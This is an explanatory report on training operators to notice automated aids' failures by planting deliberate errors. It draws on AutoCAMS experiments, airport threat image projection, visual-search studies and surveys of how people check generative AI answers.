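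5. **Make sure that trainees notice it.** Many aids give no sign that they were wrong, so the trainer may have to supply the feedback, as Bahner and colleagues did for misses. One way is to ask people to write down anything the aid got wrong before revealing the answer. A blank page means that the failure has not yet taught that person anything. The trainer can then point it out, although it is unknown whether a failure that people hear about afterwards affects them as much as one they discover for themselves.

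6. **Explain the failure.** Show trainees which reading contradicted the aid and, if possible, why the aid went wrong. The support for this is indirect and comes from the experiments on briefings, since the Berlin researchers did not test explanations of individual failures. An explanation could even backfire if trainees conclude that the aid is unreliable only for the fault they have just seen. The trainer would then find that they check that type of fault closely and go on skipping readings for the others. Examples of different errors, or an explanation of what they have in common, might help.

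7. **Test with a new failure, preferably on another day.** Repeating the same failure would test memory for a particular case. Even a new one is a poor test of an individual, because most people catch it without special training. In the second Berlin experiment, 35 of the 44 people who had met no earlier failure rejected the false diagnosis, compared with 42 of the 44 who had. Suppose that a trainer thinks it equally likely that a trainee will behave like either group. A correct rejection raises the probability that the trainee resembles the better group only from 50% to 55%. Accepting the false diagnosis lowers it to 18%.

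The trainer will learn more by also recording which information each trainee opens for the correct outputs around the test. A trainee who accepts the wrong output without opening the necessary readings should go back to the fourth step and experience another failure. A trainee who opened them all and still accepted it should explain what the readings showed. If they can't, more failures are unlikely to help until they have practiced interpreting readings by hand more.

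## Choosing which failures to show

An aid such as AFIRA can fail by staying silent or by naming the wrong cause, and a trainer has to decide which of these failures to show trainees. The choice matters because people using AutoCAMS mainly did more of the checking that would have exposed the failure they had seen. Showing whichever failure is easiest to stage may therefore not make trainees more careful about the whole aid.

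### Training with misses

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students but excluded one from the analysis for not following the set procedure for detecting faults. Everyone received the same warning, but only half experienced the two misses in training. For the others, AFIRA reported and diagnosed all ten faults correctly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

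Over the first nine faults, students who had experienced misses made 19.06 requests for readings per minute while AFIRA was silent, compared with 14.43 in the other group. The gap showed no sign of narrowing but was barely statistically significant.

The difference in errors was much clearer. When AFIRA missed the 10th fault, 18.2% of the students who had experienced misses made an omission error, compared with 80% of the others. These percentages fit 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10, and chance alone would produce a split this large less than 1% of the time.

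It is less clear how the training prevented these errors. Students who noticed the 10th fault in time had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who didn't. The training may have taught students to look more often, but also which readings to open or how to recognise a drifting value. But with so few students, the analysis could easily have missed a real link between opening more readings and noticing the fault.

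The gap had closed by the second test miss, when the error rates were 18.2% and 22.2%. Experiencing a single miss during the test apparently had the same effect as the training.

The training therefore mainly protected people against their first miss on the job. That protection may matter little if the miss would spoil a batch of milk, but it matters a great deal if the miss could kill someone. Training also matters more where misses are never discovered, because people then can't learn from them on the job.

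The misses had no visible effect on how students treated AFIRA's diagnoses. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of relevant readings they opened, and the 17 students who followed the false diagnosis at the end were split almost equally between them. This is consistent with the 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which false diagnoses in training increased only the checking of diagnoses.

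### Separate opinions or a practised check

Bahner and colleagues concluded that people judge each function of an aid separately. If so, the counting formula used earlier, (failures seen + 1) ÷ (outputs seen + 2), would apply separately to alarms and diagnoses. Students who experienced misses saw the aid fail to raise two of ten alarms and give eight correct diagnoses. The other students saw ten correct alarms and ten correct diagnoses.

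| How people count | Estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis, after misses | Same, without misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each function separately | 10% | 8.3% |
| Both functions together | 15% | 4.5% |

Experiencing misses would barely change people's opinion of the diagnoses if they count misses and wrong diagnoses separately. If they count them together, they would think a wrong diagnosis is more than three times as likely after the misses, and would be expected to check more. The results fit separate counting better, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups of about a dozen people.

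Another explanation is that the students learned a skill. Those who experienced misses got practice in watching the cabin by recording faults and hearing how well they had done, but they got none in testing a diagnosis. They could have become better at watching the cabin without changing their opinion of AFIRA.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group that records faults and gets the same feedback while AFIRA works perfectly. If that group also caught AFIRA's first miss in the test, practice would explain much of the benefit, and a trainer could achieve it without staging failures.

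### Reliance and compliance

Researchers who study warning systems make a similar distinction between compliance and reliance, which Bahner and colleagues take from Meyer. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions when the system indicates that all is well. Someone who sends a repair order because AFIRA has reported a fault is complying, and someone who leaves the readings closed because AFIRA has reported no fault is relying on it.

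False alarms, or warnings when nothing is wrong, give people a reason to act on warnings less (lower compliance), while missed problems give them a reason to depend less on the aid when it is silent (lower reliance). Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, built on earlier evidence for this pattern with two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems.

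People may react differently to false alarms and misses simply because false alarms are usually easier to notice. To address this, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two errors equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms.

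Trust fell by a similar amount with both aids, but people complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. A trainer who looked only at the trust ratings would have thought that the two kinds of failure had the same effect.

This comparison doesn't show that each error affects only one response. The same difference between the aids would appear if misses reduced compliance a little and false alarms reduced it a lot. Bahner and colleagues noted in 2008 that researchers still disagreed about whether reliance and compliance are independent.

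Both responses also differ from checking. Someone who opens every necessary reading before accepting a correct warning has complied with it, and so has someone who accepts it without opening any. A fall in compliance may mean that people check more warnings or that they ignore more of them.

Trainees can also learn something false if all the errors they see go in one direction. If an aid's only errors are missed faults, every alarm is genuine, and people can reasonably stop questioning alarms. In Bahner and colleagues' training, every fault that AFIRA reported was real and every diagnosis was correct. If the real aid both misses faults and gives false alarms, trainees need to experience both.

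### When distrust spreads

In other experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with automation that was faulty in various ways. Distrust in one function of an automatic component lowered trust in another function of the same component, but it did not spread to an independent component of the plant or to other systems.

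By that rule, distrust should have spread within AFIRA too, since one aid gives both the alarm and the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues recognized that their own results conflicted with this. But Muir and Moray's finding is about trust ratings, while Bahner and colleagues measured checking, so the Berlin students' distrust could have spread between the aid's functions without making them open more readings.

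Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation experiment twice, with 12 students each time. The plant's pump had a control that could deliver the wrong flow of milk and a display that could show the wrong flow. Each could be accurate, consistently 10% too high or randomly wrong. After each run, students rated their trust in the control and the display separately, from 0 to 100.

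In the first replication, the faults had no significant effect on either of these separate ratings. Nine of the 12 students noticed errors but could not tell how control errors differed from display errors.

The second replication gives some support for the idea that a loss of trust spreads from one component to another. A randomly wrong display lowered trust in the display by about 15 points, from 74.8 to 59.6, and trust in the control by about 12 points, from 80.8 to 69.0. The evidence that a wrong control lowers trust in the display was weak. Trust in the display fell by about 7 points when the control was consistently wrong, but not when it was randomly wrong.

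These students may have been confused about what had failed. If the display shows a flow that the operator did not ask for, the pump may be delivering the wrong flow or the display may be misreporting it. Errors in the control did not significantly lower trust in it, which also suggests that the students had trouble locating the fault.

The entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists the published version of Lee's first replication as a failure. The main disagreement was over whether trust begins as faith in the machine, so the label does not settle whether distrust spreads.

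Distrust can also spread between separate machines. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found that people in a simulated search of an office building could tell a better aid from a worse one, but working with the two together still biased how much they trusted and relied on each. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether people thought they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

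These results may differ because a failure's effect spreads to other automation when the failure seems to be evidence about it, or when people can't tell what failed. Two drones of the same type may well share a defect, and a faulty display makes it hard to judge the pump. When AFIRA overlooks a fault, however, the operator can see which function failed, and the miss gives little reason to doubt the next diagnosis. This explanation is post hoc and needs a test in which the same two functions fail in ways that are easy or hard to tell apart. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still considered it unresolved whether users judge automated subsystems separately or as one system.

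It is risky for a trainer to count on a failure in one function changing how trainees treat the others. Trainees leave some functions unchecked if the effect doesn't spread. If it does, they may stop using a function that works well, as some people did with the reliable drone, and do the work by hand instead of checking the aid.

### Easy, hard and obvious failures

Two failures of the same function can still have different effects. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), participants looked for targets with the help of an aid. For some, the aid made errors only on difficult trials. For others, it made errors either only on easy trials, where people could easily have avoided the errors themselves, or on both kinds.

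People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, which made their overall performance worse. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that gets easy cases wrong can't be trusted with hard ones. That would be sensible if the same cases were hard for the aid and for people, but they may not be.

Here distrust spread within a single function, from easy cases to hard ones, and led people to overrule the aid on the cases where they most needed help. Someone who doubts a diagnosis in AutoCAMS can check it against the readings, but when the only check is to look at the same picture again, a person who doubts the aid may just replace its judgement with a worse one. Trainers should therefore be careful about showing easy failures when trainees have no good independent information to check the aid against.

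A case can be easy to diagnose even when the aid's error is hard to notice. A leaking nitrogen valve may be easy to identify from the readings, but if AFIRA gives no alarm, nothing prompts the operator to open them. Such a failure suits training well because checking the readings is both necessary and enough to catch it.

A consistent error can be especially hard to notice. In Lee's second replication, students trusted a display that always read 10% too high almost as much as an accurate one (73.3 compared with 74.8), whereas random errors lowered trust sharply. The students may have missed the consistent error, or noticed it and allowed for it. To help people learn from this kind of failure, a trainer could have them compare the display with a second instrument.

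Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence by the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Trainers can therefore try harmless failures first, although a fall in trust does not guarantee more checking.

### A training set for three functions

Suppose a trainer is preparing operators to work with a version of AFIRA that raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and tells the operator how to control the affected subsystem during the repair. The alarm can miss a fault or sound when there is none, so the training set needs at least four failures, two for the alarm and one for each of the other functions.

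| Function | Failure to show | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Miss: a nitrogen valve leaks and AFIRA stays silent | Open tank levels and flow rates while no alarm is on |
| Alarm | False alarm: AFIRA reports a fault although the cabin is working normally | Confirm that something is wrong before ordering a repair |
| Diagnosis | False diagnosis: a valve is blocked but AFIRA reports a leak | Open the readings that distinguish a blockage from a leak |
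| Instructions | Wrong instruction: AFIRA names the right cause but says to add nitrogen when the pressure is already too high | Compare the instruction with the current pressure |

Bahner and colleagues recommended covering every automated function in training. They tested only misses, and the 2006 study tested false diagnoses, so the argument for showing the other two failures is by analogy with those results.

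Each failure should affect only one function. If AFIRA names the wrong cause and then gives instructions to match, a trainee who rejects the diagnosis never has to examine the instructions, so the wrong instruction has to follow a correct diagnosis. The false diagnosis also has to be given during a real fault, or trainees could reject it just by noticing that the cabin is working normally.

The trainer should also leave out failures that the real aid cannot produce. If the aid takes its instructions from a fixed list that engineers have checked line by line, a staged error in those instructions would teach operators to spend time on a check they don't need. They would still have to check the diagnosis, because even a correct list gives the wrong instructions if the aid misidentifies the fault.

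If there isn't time for all four, the trainer can estimate how much each failure costs when people have had no training:

yearly loss = failures per year × share that people fail to catch × loss from each uncaught failure

The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Per year | Share not caught | Hours lost each time | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 2 | 80% | 50 | 80 |
| False diagnosis | 10 | 40% | 5 | 20 |
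| False alarm | 30 | 90% | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong instruction | 1 | 50% | 20 | 10 |

On these figures, the trainer should start with misses, even though false alarms are 15 times as common. The order could change if training works much better against one failure than another. If training prevented a tenth of the losses from misses and three-quarters of those from false diagnoses, it would save 8 hours a year on misses and 15 on false diagnoses, so false diagnoses should come first.

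## Repeating failures over days and months, and the cost of too many

A trainee who catches a false diagnosis in the simulator may go on to use the real aid for years. If the trainee's caution fades, trainers will have to repeat the failures, and each repetition takes time and may make people less willing to use the aid. How often to repeat them depends on how long people keep checking after one failure, which researchers have measured well only over a few hours.

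### Days and weeks

The one-week test in the 2016 process-control experiment mainly measured errors, so it does not extend the two-hour AutoCAMS result on checking.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, ran one experiment over two days and another over four. Everyone did two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable, but the researchers told some people it was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. After the first day, people who had been told 90% judged the aid's reliability about right, while those told 60% still underestimated it at the end of the experiment. Yet the groups differed little in how they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or rose with experience.

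Participants in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study experienced failures every day, so frequent failures over four days do not necessarily make people stop using an aid. The researchers measured compliance and reliance rather than checking, so it is unknown whether the failures led anyone to check the aid.

Experiments on automated driving have followed people's trust after a malfunction, but only within a session. In two simulator experiments published in 2019, people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Halfway through, some of the cars malfunctioned and stopped safely at the roadside. In the first experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more overtaking manoeuvre.

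In the second experiment, trust did not fall significantly among people who had learned beforehand why such malfunctions happen. But they had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so either the explanation or the repetition could have limited the fall in trust. If it was the repetition, later planted failures may affect trust less than the first. The group had only 12 people, so a moderate fall could also have gone undetected.

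Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, compared trust before and after a single visit of about 90 minutes, though they call their results longitudinal. Trust fell among 50 drivers whose car had begun to follow the vehicle in front too closely on each of four drives. The trust results in all these driving experiments come from questionnaires, which do not show whether people watched the road more.

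This evidence doesn't show how often a trainer should repeat failures, so it is more practical to monitor how much people check. If the software records which information people open, the trainer can plant another failure when the share of outputs someone checks falls below a set level. People whose checking never falls that far may not need a refresher. Without such a record, the trainer can measure checking by whether people catch planted failures, as airports do with planted weapons.

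### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and explosives that they almost never find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. If so, the screener has to inspect the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

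Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. The share that screeners detected rose over time, perhaps because they became more skilled, because the airport selected better staff, or because screeners came to recognise the images. A screener who worked all four years at the average rate would have seen about 2,760 planted images, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 each. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, so many could have stayed in use throughout.

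The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those who did well on planted images also tended to do well on the covert tests. Planted images therefore measure a skill that screeners use to find real items. The results do not show that planting images improved this skill, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without them.

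Planted threats also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), about one image in six looked artificial. In one example, a laptop, watch and belt lay straight in a tray, while the planted bomb lay at an odd angle. Screeners found badly aligned threats more easily, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that fixing the alignment would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

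The equivalent for an automated aid would be a planted error that the aid could never make, or one worded slightly differently from its usual output. People could then learn to recognize planted errors without checking the aid's output.

### Looking harder or looking for the same thing

Laboratory experiments offer the comparison that the airport data lack. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did the task twice, once with 250 ordinary trials, only 10% of which contained a T, and once with 50 extra trials added that came with feedback. For about half of the students, the extra trials were scattered through the task and always contained a T. For the others, the extra trials came in a single block, and half of them contained a T.

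Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts on the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Students also took longer to decide that no T was present, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested another explanation. Planted trials drew people's eyes towards items that resembled the most frequently planted targets, but did not increase the number of items people inspected. The benefit was smaller for rarely planted targets, so it was fairly specific, as in AutoCAMS. A trainer who plants the same error every week may make people very good at finding that error but help them less with others.

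Planting targets can also make people too ready to report a problem. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), students searched noisy images for simulated tumours. The researchers added images that always contained a target, raising the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. This required about 71 planted images for every 100 genuine ones, far more than an airport uses. The researchers compared this with standard double screening, in which two people view each image and a third settles disagreements.

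In the first experiment, which used letters as targets, the planted images probably helped people find more genuine targets. But an observer took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. In the second, which used blurred discs that were easy to confuse with the background, people again found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. They had become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The two arrangements also differed in how many people viewed each image, so the planted images may not account for the whole difference.

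The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* reports a similar pattern for rare targets in general. When targets are rare, people are less willing to say that one is present, but rarity has no consistent effect on their ability to recognise one. Planting targets may largely reverse this reluctance.

For an aid, the corresponding danger is that people reject more correct outputs along with the wrong ones. This danger should be smaller when a check gives a clear answer, such as whether the nitrogen flow matches AFIRA's diagnosis, than when checking means making a difficult judgement a second time.

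These experiments also bear on whether to group planted failures or spread them out. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, however, the effect of such bursts wears off over a few dozen trials. If the same held for an aid that produces 200 outputs a day, an early-morning burst of failures would lose its effect by lunchtime. Four failures spread evenly over the day would come about 50 outputs apart.

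The analogy with threat image projection is loose, because that practice plants targets rather than failures of an aid. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners received no alerts from an aid. They learned that a bag may contain a weapon, whereas planted false diagnoses are meant to teach people that the aid may be wrong. The airport practice most resembles training in which an aid misses problems, since no alert points to the weapon. It is a weaker guide to the effects of false diagnoses, and its results concern detection rather than how much people checked.

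### More checking or less use

Suppose two operators have just seen AFIRA give a false diagnosis. One now opens the necessary readings before accepting each diagnosis, while the other ignores AFIRA and finds every fault by hand. Both have become more cautious, but the first keeps most of the aid's benefit and adds only the effort of checking, while the second loses all of the benefit. A third operator might glance at the readings and reject some correct diagnoses, losing the benefit of that advice despite having checked it.

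Several well-known experiments on how people react to an aid's errors examine whether people use the aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

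Explaining a deliberate failure may stop people from abandoning a good aid, but it may also reassure them so much that they see less need to check. A trainer can reduce that risk by explaining how to detect the error as well as why it happened.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. People then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

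People could either use the model or do without it, and they had no independent way to test a forecast before the outcome was known. The result is therefore a poor guide to what operators will do when they can open a gauge to check the aid in a second or two, but it is a serious warning about aids whose outputs are hard to check.

An experiment at Dalhousie University tested whether people return to an aid that improves. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour was more common, after an aid had given its answer. For 53 people, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Their trust fell throughout, even during the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right.

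Nobody told these people whether they or the aid had answered correctly. Dalhousie University's account suggests that they may have decided early that the aid was not worth considering and stopped assessing it, and so could not notice it improving. Too many failures may therefore end the checking that would restore confidence. But people's answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they probably still followed its advice at least sometimes.

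An aid that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing, and few employers would install one. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% accuracy, and trust rose as it improved. The lesson for trainers is to avoid making an aid look useless in its first few outputs, which can easily happen if a short training session is mostly failures.

Extra checks take time and attention, even for people who keep using the aid. In AutoCAMS, the radio icon appears about twice a minute. If a check takes ten seconds, an icon will appear during roughly one check in three, and the operator has to respond late or interrupt the check. In a control room, the interruption might be a telephone call or a second alarm.

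A trainer should therefore record how much people check the aid, how many of its correct outputs they reject, and how much work they do without it. If checking rises and the other two stay level, the failures are having the intended effect. If people start rejecting correct outputs or working without the aid, more failures are likely to make matters worse.

### How many failures to plant

Planted failures are worthwhile if they help people catch enough real ones to repay the time they take. Suppose that a person handles 200 outputs a day, of which 0.5% are wrong. That is an average of one real failure a day. The example also rests on these assumptions, all of them invented:

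- A check takes 20 seconds and exposes every wrong output.
- People cannot tell beforehand which outputs are wrong, so they check right and wrong ones equally often.
- A real failure that nobody notices takes two hours to put right.
- Each planted failure takes another 30 seconds, for the feedback and a second look at the genuine output.
- People check 30% of outputs without planted failures, 60% with four planted failures a day and 75% with 20.

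| Planted per day | Time spent checking | Time spent on planted failures | Real failures missed per day | Time lost to missed failures | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 min | 0 min | 0.70 | 84 min | 104 min |
| 4 | 40 min | 2 min | 0.40 | 48 min | 90 min |
| 20 | 50 min | 10 min | 0.25 | 30 min | 90 min |

Four planted failures a day save 14 minutes. Twenty save no more time, but they help the person catch about one more real failure a week. That might justify planting twenty if real failures can injure someone.

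The result depends on how much time a missed failure wastes. Four planted failures add 22 minutes of work and prevent 0.3 missed failures a day, so they save time only if a missed failure wastes more than about 73 minutes. If it wastes half an hour, planting failures loses a net 13 minutes a day.

The assumed checking rates are the weakest part of the example, because no experiment has measured how often people check in daily work with planted failures. If four planted failures raised checking only from 30% to 35%, they would save less than a minute a day.

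Planting failures can also persuade people to do checks that aren't worth the time. By the cost-benefit rule for checking, a check saves time here only if a missed failure wastes more than 67 minutes (20 seconds ÷ 0.005). But with four planted failures and one real one, 2.5% of outputs appear to be wrong. Someone who took them all for real failures would think checking worthwhile whenever a miss wastes more than about 13 minutes. If a miss actually wastes between 13 and 67 minutes, that person would lose time by checking. Telling people how many failures are planted would correct the estimate, but it might also remove much of their reason to check.

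Disuse could quickly cancel the gain. Suppose the four planted failures also lead the person to do a tenth of the work, or 20 items, by hand, and each takes two minutes longer. This adds 40 minutes a day. Even if the person never makes a mistake by hand, avoiding checks and missed failures on those items saves only about nine minutes. The day is then 17 minutes longer than it was without planted failures.

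When few images are planted, it also takes longer to judge individual screeners. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. At four images a day, that takes 25 working days. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 211 images in the first five half-years of their data, or about 40 to 53 working days at the same rate, so a trainer who sends someone for retraining after two missed images is mostly reacting to chance.

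### Stopping a planted failure before it does harm

A fictitious gun exists only on the screener's display, so nobody is in danger if the screener misses it. A planted false diagnosis could lead to a real repair order, and a planted error in a prescription could reach a patient. The software therefore has to stop a planted error after the person accepts it and before it takes effect.

To do this, the system stores the genuine output and marks the altered one in a way the user cannot see. If the user rejects the altered output, the system displays a notice that it was planted. If the user accepts it, the system blocks the order and displays an explanation of the error. In both cases, the system then shows the genuine output, and the user has to make a new decision about it, just as a screener has to inspect the bag again.

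The second decision needs a full check, because the genuine output may be wrong too, and people may relax at this point. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted no image in it, and they recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. Users of an aid could likewise expect the system to stop any error they accept, although it can stop only the planted ones. The feedback should therefore make clear that a real failure would have gone through.

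The block also has to cover every way an output can leave the screen. If a nurse reads a dose aloud to a colleague, or an operator copies a diagnosis into a handover note, a planted error may spread before anyone clicks to accept it. The system should withdraw unanswered planted errors before a shift ends and plant none during an emergency, when even 30 seconds may matter.

When people act on an output without first confirming it in the software, there is no way to stop a planted failure in time. Trainers should keep deliberate failures out of live work and use a simulator or past cases with known outcomes. This takes people away from their jobs, and they know they are in training.

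## Failures experienced with generative AI

Chatbots and other generative AI tools sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. If the AutoCAMS result applies to these tools, people who have caught a chatbot in an error can be expected to check its later answers more than people who haven't. Many users say they began checking more after catching an error. To test this, researchers would have to reveal an error to some users but not others and then record what both groups check. Each study described here lacks at least one of these steps.

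### What users say about their own checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. In one open question, they asked whether people checked the results they got from generative AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never.

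Some people said they checked because they had seen mistakes, such as references that didn't exist. Others had checked at first but felt less need to as they came to trust the answers. These accounts resemble the two feedback loops the Berlin researchers proposed. Kelley and colleagues give no figures for either group, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. They would catch absurd answers this way but miss false ones that seemed plausible.

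Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68% had noticed hallucinations and another 14% weren't sure. About half said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a lot of it. Yet 38% said they always verified the output and 51% said they sometimes did. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have kept their trust and still checked at least some answers. Trust and checking therefore seem partly separate here, as they were in AutoCAMS.

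### More checking among people with reliability problems

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they did to make the tools usable. Among the 385 people in the main analysis, 91.5% of those who reported reliability problems said they verified the output, compared with 80.8% of the others.

The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that failures led people to check. About 37% of the people who checked reported reliability problems, compared with 18% of those who didn't (calculated back from the percentages). This may be because checking uncovers errors. Another possible reason is that people whose work demands accuracy both check more and complain more about unreliable answers. The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues have the same weakness, since someone who checks often will have found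 more mistakes to mention.

The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. Oyemike and colleagues asked about "challenges and/or concerns", so respondents could report a problem they feared but had never experienced. Respondents also chose missing sources about twice as often as wrong answers, and an answer without a source may still be right.

The researchers counted people as not verifying if the only option they chose was "I find the answers from AI tools satisfactory". Someone who had received wrong answers might avoid that option even if they never checked anything. Part of the gap could therefore come from the questionnaire.

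### Using the tool less

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 577 US participants to watch an AI tool make one, three or five errors while attempting ten diagrams, so differences between the groups could be attributed to the errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it got right. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

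Someone who cared only about money and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Perhaps people thought ten diagrams were too few to judge by, or doubted they could write prompts as good as those in the demonstration.

Errors on the simplest diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than errors on the most complex ones, and the difference was not significant. In the earlier experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, however, errors on easy tasks reduced trust in the aid more than errors on difficult ones.

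The bids measure willingness to use the tool, not how much people check it. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants did not see the results of their own prompts until the end, so they had nothing to check. A person who bids less might use the tool more carefully or stop using it.

One interviewee in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using a chatbot to find research papers after it repeatedly gave "fake responses". The interviewee reasoned that sorting through them would take at least as long as finding the right information directly. Other interviewees looked answers up elsewhere or compared the output of several models.

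### Experiments that record checks

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that got three of them wrong. A browser extension recorded which web pages they opened. Nearly three-quarters of them consulted ordinary websites either for every question (82 people) or for none (63 people). Participants were no more likely to look up a wrong answer than a right one.

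Yazan and colleagues also found that the correctness of the first answer did not significantly predict how much people checked. People whose first answer was right were, if anything, slightly more likely to open ordinary websites, the opposite of what one would expect from the AutoCAMS result.

This experiment is a poor test of the effect because participants were not told that the first answer was wrong. Those who accepted it without looking it up had therefore not experienced a failure in the sense used here. The experiment was also small for this purpose. By a standard calculation, two groups of about 100 people give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, such as 50% checking in one group and 70% in the other.

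People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer websites. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have given low ratings because their checks had exposed errors.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and recorded when participants clicked on links or searched the web. They did this mainly to compare ways of showing how uncertain the AI was. Among participants who saw no uncertainty information, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

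Some participants said they had checked because an AI tool had given them wrong answers before the study. Others noticed the AI's mistake when a link in its answer didn't work. One click exposes a broken link, which is unusual for a chatbot error. Villavicencio and colleagues focused on the uncertainty displays, and their main analyses do not compare participants' checking before and after noticing an error.

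Researchers could test the effect of a failure directly by telling a random half of the participants that the first answer was wrong, then recording what everyone looks up for the remaining questions. If most people always or never check, the test would need many participants. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who check would take about 390 people per group.

### False answers in the classroom

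*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to training with deliberate failures. In the study, 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Hidden software rated each pupil's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any rating was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but still fluent.

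The middle and high school pupils rated their awareness of hallucinations higher after the course than before it. But their lessons also covered how to detect hallucinations, and every pupil used the software that produced the false answers. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much the false answers contributed to the increase.

Greater awareness also doesn't show that pupils checked more. The software had a fact-checking feature that sent a reply to a second AI model. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that future studies use interaction logs to see when children accept, question or fact-check an answer.

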